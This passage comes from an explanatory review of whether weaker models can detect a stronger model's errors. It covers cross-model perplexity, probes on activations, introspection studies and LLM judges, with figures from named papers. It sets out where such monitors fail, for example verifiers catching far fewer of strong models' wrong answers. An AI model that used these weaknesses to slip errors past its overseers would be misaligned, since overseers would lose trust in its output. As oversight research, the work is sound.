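where y_t is the t-th of the answer's T tokens and p_v is the second model's probability. The formula amounts to multiplying the probabilities, taking the T-th root and inverting the result. A higher value means that the second model finds the answer less likely.

Suppose someone asks when the United States entered the Second World War, and the target wrongly replies "In 1942", which splits into the tokens "In", "19" and "42". If the second model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.02, their product is 0.008, the cube root of that is 0.2, and the perplexity is 1/0.2, or 5. If it instead gives "41" a probability of 0.9 as the last token, the correct answer, "In 1941", has a perplexity of about 1.4.

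Perplexity can also rise because the second model finds the wording of a correct answer unusual. In the same example, if the target opens its correct answer with a word that the second model would rarely use, so that the first probability is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the perplexity rises to 5.2, slightly higher than that of the wrong answer. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) found that LLaMA's probabilities detected false statements in GPT-3's text noticeably less well than GPT-3's own, and notes that LLaMA gives low probability to text unlike its own style. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports little difference between large and small scoring models, but those models and the one whose text they scored all came from OpenAI, so differences of style may have mattered less.

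Gorbett and Jana's second measure, cross-model entropy, is less sensitive to wording. At each position in the answer, it measures how widely the second model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, and then takes the average:

$$\mathrm{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_v(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_v(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the wartime example, a second model that is 90% sure of "41" has low entropy at that position even if the target wrote "42". Entropy therefore picks up the second model's general uncertainty about the subject but misses cases where it confidently disagrees with the target.

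The researchers tested both measures on pairs drawn from seven open models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the entropy of the target's own output. Its advantage was small on GSM8K's school mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58). On TriviaQA with supporting passages, cross-model perplexity did worse than the target's own entropy (0.66 against 0.73), and cross-model entropy did slightly better than both (0.74).

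### How good was the second model?

On MMLU, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity had almost no correlation with the accuracy gap between the two models (0.11, p = 0.72, so chance alone would often produce a correlation that large). Gorbett and Jana take this as evidence that a second model trained differently can be enough, even if it isn't more capable. On its face, this is encouraging for using a weaker model to check a stronger one.

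But in every pair the paper reports, the second model was at least as accurate as the target. The correlation covers leads of about 5 to 47 percentage points, so it can't show what happens when the second model is less accurate. The paper acknowledges that it did not test this case directly. TriviaQA with passages could have provided an example, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse there than the 1-billion one (43% against 55%), but this is the only pair missing from that benchmark's results.

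Sorting the MMLU pairs by the accuracy of the second model, instead of by the gap, gives a different impression.

| Second model | Its accuracy on MMLU | Pairs | Mean AUROC of its perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 6 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 5 | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 56% | 1 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-1B | 43% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42% | 1 | 0.57 |

The targets differ from row to row, but the pattern also holds for a single target. For the tiny Gemma model, which answers 24% of the exam correctly, the AUROC was 0.83 with Qwen2.5-7B as the second model, 0.71 with Llama-3-8B and under 0.57 with either of the two small models. So the second model's ability mattered on MMLU. The gap doesn't show this because a second model with a 19-point lead, for example, can be good or poor.

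The signal works mostly when the second model favors the right answer. In the pair that the paper examines most closely on this exam, perplexity was about nine times higher when only the target was wrong than in the other cases, including questions that both models got wrong. A simpler method, checking whether the second model gives the same answer, did about as well as perplexity on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749, over pairs with a gap above five points) and far better on GSM8K (0.898 against 0.623).

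Agreement is less useful when the second model is weaker than the target. If the target answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the second model answers 60 correctly, the second model must disagree with at least 30 of the target's correct answers, because it can agree with a correct answer only when it is correct itself. The target has only 10 wrong answers, so at least three-quarters of the disagreements are false alarms. Perplexity reduces this problem by giving less weight to disagreement when the second model is unsure, but it can't make up for knowledge that the second model lacks.

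### Smaller models scoring the actions of agents

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), a later paper, comes closer to the missing test. It used open models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to score the tool calls of AI agents, which are structured commands such as a database query or a refund. Two of the five agents ran on closed frontier models, but another ran on a model with 20 billion parameters, smaller than the larger scorer. The paper doesn't report how well the scoring models would do the tasks themselves, so the gap in ability between scorers and agents is unknown.

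The basic score was the probability that the second model gave to the values in a call, such as a name or an amount. Across seven sets of tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.75. A refinement discounts values that are common whatever the user wants, by computing

$$\log p(\text{value} \mid \text{context with request}) - \log p(\text{value} \mid \text{context without request})$$

If the user's request raises the probability of "Lisbon" from 0.003 to 0.3, the difference in log probability is 4.6. If it raises the probability of the default currency from 0.85 to 0.9, the difference is only 0.06, so the currency has little effect on the score. On simple function calls by three agents outside the closed family, this refined score reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 and beat each agent's stated confidence. On the two closed models, it reached 0.72 to 0.77, while repeated sampling reached only 0.57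 to 0.62 because the models produced an identical call 94 to 96% of the time. The method that took GPT-4 to 84.6 may therefore be of little use on such agents.

Halving the size of the scoring model changed the AUROC of the basic score by less than 0.015. Tool calls differ from MMLU, where the smallest models did poorly. The correct value for a tool call is often in the user's request, so the scorer needs careful reading more than knowledge. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that someone could judge by reading them, and they did not test scorers of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

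They also found that the score's relationship to correctness can reverse. When a correct call needs an unusual value, the second model may assign a higher probability to a generic wrong call, so high probability becomes a sign of error. An operator needs some labeled examples of each kind of task to find out which direction applies, which makes the method less appealing because it was supposed to need no labels.

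The evidence is less favourable for whole tasks. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) used Qwen-3.8 27B to score agents that ran on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The surrogate score was the length-normalised probability that Qwen assigned to the agent's final action, which is the inverse of cross-model perplexity. Its AUROC was 0.47 on software repairs, 0.61 on office workflows and 0.46 on long tasks that require specialised skills. Asking Qwen to read the agent's record and state its confidence instead gave AUROCs of 0.66, 0.60 and 0.65, respectively.

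On the software repairs, the surrogate score had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for Qwen's stated confidence, but only because the scores clustered near the agents' average success rate. They averaged 0.69, and 73% of the repairs succeeded. The weak ranking may be due to which tokens are scored. A wrong value in a tool call appears in those tokens, whereas an agent can make a mistake early in a long task and still finish with an ordinary last step.

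## What is lost without access to the stronger model's internals?

The stronger model's activations might carry information about whether its answer is right that never appears in the text, and a predictor without access to those activations could not recover it. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own minds, and AI researchers have borrowed it for this question.

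The usual test trains two predictors on the same records of what the target got right and wrong. One reads the target's own activations as it processes a question, and the other reads the activations of a different model processing the same text. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, call the difference in their scores the premium gap:

$$\text{premium gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}\big(f(h_{\text{target}}(q))\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}\big(f(h_{\text{outsider}}(q))\big)$$

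Here h(q) is a model's internal state after it has read question q, and f is the trained predictor. A positive gap suggests private information but doesn't prove it, because a model that understands the questions better will also predict errors better, whichever model makes them. To separate the two explanations, researchers can have each of two models predict both its own errors and the other's.

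### Two large models predicting each other

Xiao and colleagues did this with whole language models instead of small classifiers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, which answers 83.5% of MMLU correctly, and Llama3-70B, which answers 78.3%, to predict their own results and each other's. The table gives the AUROC of each pairing.

| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
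| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge. If self-knowledge also helped, Qwen's lead should be larger when it predicts itself than when it predicts the other model. Its lead was larger when the predictors saw only the question (0.031 for itself, 0.006 for the other model), but smaller when they also saw the response (0.054 and 0.087).

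The researchers emphasize accuracy. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. This is weak evidence because always predicting success would also have been correct about 78% of the time. The AUROC figures are more informative, and they support the same conclusion.

Further tests across five model families, with sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent advantage for self-prediction. In one test, five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters judged one another's answers without training for the task. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. It scored 0.822 on Gemma3-4B's answers, while Gemma3-4B scored 0.587 on its own answers.

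But Qwen3-8B was also the best judge of itself, scoring 0.794, while the best of the other four models scored 0.716. This is the case that matters for a weak overseer, and the test can't show whether the other models did worse because they lacked private information or only because they had less knowledge of the subjects.

### Learning from many models' mistakes

If a model has no special insight into its own errors, the best training data for a checker may be other models' errors. The generalized correctness model, the Qwen3-8B checker trained on the records of eight models, is based on this idea. Xiao and colleagues compared it with eight specialists, each a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on one target's record, and kept the total amount of training equal. The general checker's AUROC was higher by 0.041 on average. It was higher even than that of the specialist trained only on Qwen3-8B's own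 answers (0.867 versus 0.835).

One version of the general checker saw only the question, the chosen letter and the target model's name. Removing the name lowered its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the specialists' 0.810, so most of what the checker learned was about questions and answers in general rather than particular models. It also worked on Qwen3-32B, a stronger model whose record it had never seen, scoring 0.877, compared with 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's untrained judgement of its own answers.

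Seeing the target's full response instead of just the letter raised the general checker's accuracy from about 79% to 83%, and the specialists' from about 75% to 81%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a bare "4". But the responses averaged 198 tokens, and those to mathematics questions often ran past 1,000 and included working, so a checker could also have gained from spotting a faulty step. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either would help explain why a checker loses so little without access to the target's internals, since some of the target's internal uncertainty shows in its text.

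The checker's ranking ability also transferred to a new kind of question, while that of question-only predictors mostly has not. After training on MMLU alone, it scored 0.896 on TriviaQA, matching a specialist trained on TriviaQA. Its probabilities transferred less well, with a calibration error of 0.105 compared with the specialist's 0.023. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

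### The questions on which models differ

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these tests missed a real private signal because models tend to get the same questions right. In their experiments, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose Gemma's activations contain a private sign that Gemma is about to recall a fact correctly. Llama usually succeeds on the same questions, so a probe on Gemma's activations can use that sign to predict Llama's success. This probe may then do as well as a probe on Llama's own activations, even though each model has private information.

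The experiments used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2), with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. The probes read each model's state at the end of the question, before it began to answer. On the full factual test sets, there was no premium gap for Llama or Qwen and a small one for Gemma. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting whether the other two were correct, so its advantage may just reflect better representations.

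The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model of the pair got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. One model's success on them always means the other's failure, so a retrained probe could have learned to reverse the outsider's signal.

On factual questions, the target model's own internal states now predicted whether it answered correctly better than any outside model's states did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics, they had no advantage. This makes sense if factual errors depend on what a particular model memorised, while mathematical errors depend on how hard the problem is, which any competent model can partly estimate. Results from different layers, the successive stages of a model's computation, fit this account. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers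 and became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through, about where other research places the retrieval of facts.

The private signal is small, however. In a later run that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible outsider, the factual gap for the three original targets was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. The paper also gives each gap as a share of the distance between the outsider's score and a perfect 1. Together, the two figures imply that the targets' own states scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, compared with roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test sets. So even with access to the target's own states, a probe could barely tell which of the disputed answers would be wrong.

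Part of the gap may also come from selecting disputed questions. Signs that an outside model will itself answer correctly are normally a useful clue to whether the stronger model will, but they mislead on disputed questions, and some of the outside probes fell slightly below chance. The evidence for private information still stands, since a clue can only mislead in this way if it is specific to one model. But the gap overstates what an overseer would lose on an ordinary mix of questions.

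Qwen-3-32B was also a target, with only the smaller models as outsiders. Across all the factual questions, the best smaller model's states predicted Qwen-3-32B's errors at least as well as Qwen-3-32B's own states did. On the disputed questions, its own states predicted better for TriviaQA (by 0.022) and HotpotQA (by 0.015), but not for the third set, Mintaka.

One further experiment helps explain why predictors without access to the target's internals do so well. Ashuach and colleagues removed everything from the questions except names and nouns. On factual questions, probes on the target's states kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance. Almost any model can detect that a question is about an obscure person. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the probes fell to chance, because terms such as "savings account" and "$50" don't show how hard a problem is.

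### A correct verdict behind a wrong answer

Many arguments for reading a model's internals compare probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's activations, with the model's self-reports. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained probes on six models. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the best probe correctly predicted whether an answer was right about 78% of the time. Asking the model for its confidence gave 60%, barely better than always guessing the more common outcome. The study didn't test an outside model, so it doesn't show whether one could have matched the probe without access to the activations.

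*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added negation. The model answered YES every time, but a probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on types of argument that the probe had not been trained on.

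The researchers found that the verdict was lost when the model turned its scores into an answer. Before answering, the model computes a raw score for each possible token. The margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. All 1,200 margins were positive, so the model answered YES every time, but the margins were usually higher for valid conclusions, and ranking the problems by margin alone gave an AUROC of 0.887. For example, a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.6 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.2 both get a YES. Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.9, the value that Villuri and colleagues fitted, separates them. This change raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples did about as well.

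Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output scores, which only some companies provide with a model's answers. The probe added 0.076 to the AUROC for the smallest model, but only 0.010 for a 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Another model could also have caught these errors without access to this model's internals. Because this model always answers YES, it is wrong exactly when the conclusion is invalid, so predicting its errors only requires judging the logic. Probes on Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from another family, scored 0.990 on the same problems, and Phi answered 92% of them correctly when asked directly.

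When the models had to write their own conclusions, internal access looked even less useful. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used ten surface features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, scored 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the model's activations. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to detect from the text alone.

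### Can models introspect?

The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from models predicting their own behavior, rather than whether an answer is wrong. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a given prompt, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

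A model could predict the second character of its own reply by working out the reply internally and then reading off that character, which an outsider can't do without a copy of the model. This helps much less with predicting correctness because, as Binder and colleagues point out, whether an answer is right depends on the world, which the model can't access directly. The advantage also disappeared on a task closer to error prediction, forecasting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict properties of their own long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

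Song, Mahowald and Hu (*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 2025) argue that one model may fail to predict another just because the two are built and trained differently. They therefore compared 21 open models, including versions that differed only in their random starting values. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, then checked how well its replies matched the probabilities that it and the other models gave those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. This is good evidence against privileged access in that task, but it doesn't refute Binder's result, because these models weren't trained to predict themselves.

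The most useful definition of introspection for an overseer comes from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025). It requires a model to learn about itself through a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of compute or less. In the paper's experiments, models estimated temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, no better for themselves than for other models.

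Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, apply a similar standard to experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. In one such experiment, Llama 3 70B had sorted examples into three classes with 46% accuracy, but a simple classifier that saw only two names from each prompt, and no activations, reached 50%. Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its states as its own states, not just have them. This requirement matters for claims about self-awareness but not for error detection, because a probe can use a state whether or not the model represents it that way.

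### Errors that need inside access

Even if the stronger model's internals contain a private signal about its errors, an operator may get most of the same information more easily from its output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what activations add to a detector that already has the question, the response, the token probabilities and the results of repeated sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B had to recall the catalogue numbers of security weaknesses, adding activations raised the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.975. On multiple-choice questions about security, it rose from 0.769 to 0.808. The text part of the detector only counted words and character sequences, so a verifier that knew something about security might have achieved part of the second gain without activations.

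An outside model may not be at a disadvantage in locating errors within a long response either. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, used the activations of SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to find the token at which Mistral-7B began to hallucinate. Classifiers using SmolLM2's activations did better than those using Mistral's own for three of the five classifier types tested. The test included only 57 such tokens, so this result is at most a hint.

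A checker without access to the target's internals may therefore catch errors that come from the difficulty of the question, that show in the wording or working, or that contradict facts it has learned. The errors most likely to require inside access come from gaps in the target's memory that can't be detected from the question. Suppose a target has learned the birthplace of one minor composer but not of another who is equally obscure. The two questions look alike, and if the target answers both with a plausible town in the same confident tone, a checker that has learned neither birthplace has little evidence of which answer is wrong. Repeated sampling may expose some of these guesses, because a guess is more likely to change between attempts. If the target gives the same wrong town every time, its activations may still hold a trace of the failed recall, but the near-chance scores on disputed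 factual questions suggest that today's probes would often miss it too.

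## Can a model check an answer it could not have produced?

Reading the target's answer only helps a weak verifier if checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. This is clearly true of some problems. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and many of them seem to take far more work to solve. Such answers are easy to check because they contain the evidence that they are correct, so the checker doesn't need the skill it took to find them.

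Most answers, such as a "C" on a multiple-choice question, contain nothing that shows they are right. Some answers may be harder to check than to produce. For example, a program can look correct and still fail on an input that nobody thought to try.

### Recognition without recall

Models have a weaker version of the same advantage with facts, because they can sometimes recognise an answer they couldn't have recalled. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by training eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model could tell the correct answer from a corrupted one before it could supply the answer itself. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to supply the answers, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

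Recent commercial models follow the same pattern. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could recall and recognise the facts that people had written about most. They could recognise but not recall more obscure facts, and could do neither with the most obscure ones.

So a weak verifier might catch false statements about facts it has half learned. But this experiment compared two abilities of the same model, and the result depends on which wrong answers the model has to reject. As Davidson and colleagues point out, "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France, and a strong model's mistakes are presumably more like "London". Outdated facts are another problem, because when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave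 the new answer but still accepted the old one.

### Judges that solve the problem first

Models often check an answer by working out their own and comparing the two, which is the main reason to doubt that they can check an answer they could not have produced. In one problem from *Variation in Verification*, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls of the same color among his six, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, came up with 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

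*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's ability to judge an answer depends on its ability to answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the models' answers. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered a question correctly itself.

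The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts when marking single answers as right or wrong. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong | Questions it had got wrong, with an expert's answer to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
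| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions they had got wrong, the judges did little better than chance. Part of the drop in kappa could be an artefact, because kappa tends to fall when nearly all the answers to a question are wrong, which is more likely on hard questions. But when the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, which fixes the proportion of wrong answers at half, GPT-4o's kappa still fell from 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.30 on the others.

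The last column of the table is the best evidence that the judges could mark responses but lacked the right answers. Giving them an expert's answer restored most of the agreement on the same questions and responses. GPT-4o's kappa on the paired answers fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it was given its own wrong answer to consult.

Newer studies have similar results. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers it catches and the share of correct answers it accepts, was 0.645 without help. It rose to 0.852 when the judge received the relevant knowledge and to 0.919 when it received only a reference answer. Part of the reference's advantage is that the judge can simply check whether an answer matches it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that the judge often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what it had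 learned in training. These references were artificial, but the result suggests that a judge's own answer can influence its verdict even when it is told to use the reference.

### Is judging ever easier than solving?

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared how well models solve questions with how well they judge answers to the same questions. They collected 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. A judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and inconsistent choices counted as errors. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved and the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

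| Model | Mathematics: solved | Mathematics: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | Overall: solved | Overall: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

The scores for solving and judging aren't on comparable scales, although Tan and colleagues emphasise how close the overall figures are. A solver has to find the answer among as many as ten options, or write it from scratch, while a judge only chooses between two. A judge that guessed afresh each time would be right in both orders on 25% of pairs, and one that picked an answer at random and kept to it in both orders would be right on 50%. The models' rankings are more informative. All four rank in the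 same order for judging as for solving, though four models is a small sample.

The difference between subjects is harder to dismiss. All four models were better at judging answers than at solving problems in mathematics, but worse in coding, even though a guess is far more likely to be right when judging. A faulty step in a calculation may be visible on the page, but telling a working program from one with a subtle bug may require tracing both through cases that neither answer mentions. There were only 56 pairs in mathematics and 42 in coding, but the gaps in coding are large.

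Training can weaken the link between judging and solving. A reward model, which learns from examples of preferred answers to give each response a score, reached 62.3% on the same pairs. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 40.9% as a judge. It also outscored GPT-4o, the model whose answers it was judging. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one. The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, because it scores each answer separately and so can't lose points for changing its choice when the answers swap places. A judge fine-tuned from the same small Llama and tested in both orders scored 53.4%, still a clear improvement over the original Llama.

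### Fifteen models judging one another

*Variation in Verification* examines how the problem, the target and the verifier each affect verification. The researchers used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each model judged answers from all 15, including its own. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks, eight in mathematics, three in verbal reasoning and one in college-level knowledge. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all the models.

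The researchers drew eight attempts from each set of 64, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning about each attempt before giving a verdict.

A strong target model fails mostly on hard problems, while a weak one also fails on easy ones, so a lower catch rate for the strong model might only reflect harder problems. The researchers therefore compared catch rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each model per problem. They compared the acceptance of correct answers only on problems that every model had got right at least once. They repeated the random choice of answers eight times and averaged the results.

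Verifiers rejected correct answers much more often on hard problems than on easy ones, but the rate at which they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. To explain the false alarms, the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to check GPT-4o's written verdicts for mistakes in any solution GPT-4o had worked out itself. It found such mistakes in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems. This makes solving the problem and comparing answers a major cause of false alarms, though the figure covers only one verifier, depends on GPT-4.1-mini's ability to spot mistakes, and leaves most of the false alarms unexplained.

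Solving and comparing can even make a verifier worse than a coin toss. Suppose a verifier solves a multiple-choice problem with probability s and accepts the target's answer only if it matches its own. It then accepts a correct answer with probability s. If the problem has n options, and the two models' wrong answers are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, its catch rate is

$$s + (1-s)\,\frac{n-2}{n-1}$$

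If the verifier can't solve a problem with three options (s = 0), it rejects every correct answer and catches only half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25. The researchers give this as the reason verifiers scored below 0.5 on the hardest verbal reasoning problems, some of which had three options. With ten options, the balanced accuracy would be 0.44, much closer to chance.

In mathematics, where a wrong answer could be almost any number, the formula gives a catch rate close to 1 for a verifier that relies entirely on its own solution. Such a verifier would also reject every correct answer that it had failed to find itself. But the actual verifiers usually accepted well over 70% of correct answers, and their catch rates fell steeply as the targets got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical errors but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B, a newer model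 that is smaller but better at mathematics. Unless Qwen2.5-72B kept making the same mistakes as Qwen3-32B, its verdicts must have depended heavily on the reasoning it was reading.

A verifier's approval tells us little if the verifier catches few wrong answers. Suppose a target model is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the verifier catches 68% of the wrong answers, 87% of the answers it approves are correct. If it catches only 17%, that figure drops to 73%, barely above the 70% the target achieves without a verifier.

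### When does a better verifier help?

Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. But the benefit of a more capable verifier depended on the problem's difficulty.

On medium problems, which the average model solved 40 to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own success rate, with correlations above 0.9, but on hard problems it barely rose. In mathematics, for instance, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems in one hard group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. The researchers suggest that even the best of these models was too weak on the hard problems for a gain in ability to matter.

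Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to check answers to it well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers on those problems differed by about 0.1. A verifier also has to find the flaw in an argument it didn't write, which may use an approach it would never have taken.

The practical test kept only the answers that a verifier approved and measured how much accuracy improved. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the improvement was greatest for fairly weak target models. On one group of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by only 2.5 afterwards. For strong target models, the improvement was never more than about 10 points. Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen2.5-7B helped much with these models, so Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well as GPT-4o. This is discouraging for oversight,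 since replacing the weak verifier with a much stronger one would have gained very little.

### Why are strong models' mistakes harder to catch?

The researchers attribute this to strong models making fewer obvious errors, such as self-contradictions. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, add up to an even number. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its statements don't contradict each other.

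To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini look for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers in 98,782 wrong responses. The share of responses with at least one of these flaws fell as the target models became more capable.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Surface errors and catch rates both fall as the 15 targets get stronger, but many other things also change between a weak model and a strong one. A more direct test would take a single target and compare the catch rates for its wrong answers with and without surface errors. The labelling is also somewhat circular, because if strong models' mistakes are hard for verifiers to see, GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some of them too.

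Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong every time, so the problem is likely to survive the filter for problems that every model got wrong at least once. A verifier is right to approve that correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an older benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. But to account for the whole fall from 68% to 17%, at least half of the problems that passed the filter would need faulty keys, which isn't plausible for such widely used benchmarks.

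Evidence from programming suggests that persuasive reasoning isn't the whole explanation either. Programming benchmarks usually check a program by running it on test cases, so persuasive writing can't affect the result. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reported that stronger models' wrong programs passed such tests more often than weaker models' wrong programs did. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same on three sets of programming problems. A stronger model's wrong program is probably closer to being right, so it fails on fewer inputs.

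For verifiers that give a score instead of a yes or no, Iyengar attributes the effect to the threshold. A threshold that works for a weak target accepts too many wrong answers from a strong one, which the operator could correct by raising it. This may also have happened in the 15-model study, where verifiers accepted more of the strong targets' answers, both correct and wrong. But the threshold probably doesn't explain all of it. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of the weak target's correct answers and 97% of the strong target's (both figures are invented). If its underlying scores followed bell curves of equal width, the two catch rates would correspond to an AUROC of 0.89 for the weak target and 0.74 for the strong one. In this example, the modest rise in accepted correct answers doesn't make up for the large loss of caught errors.

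### Do newer models behave the same way?

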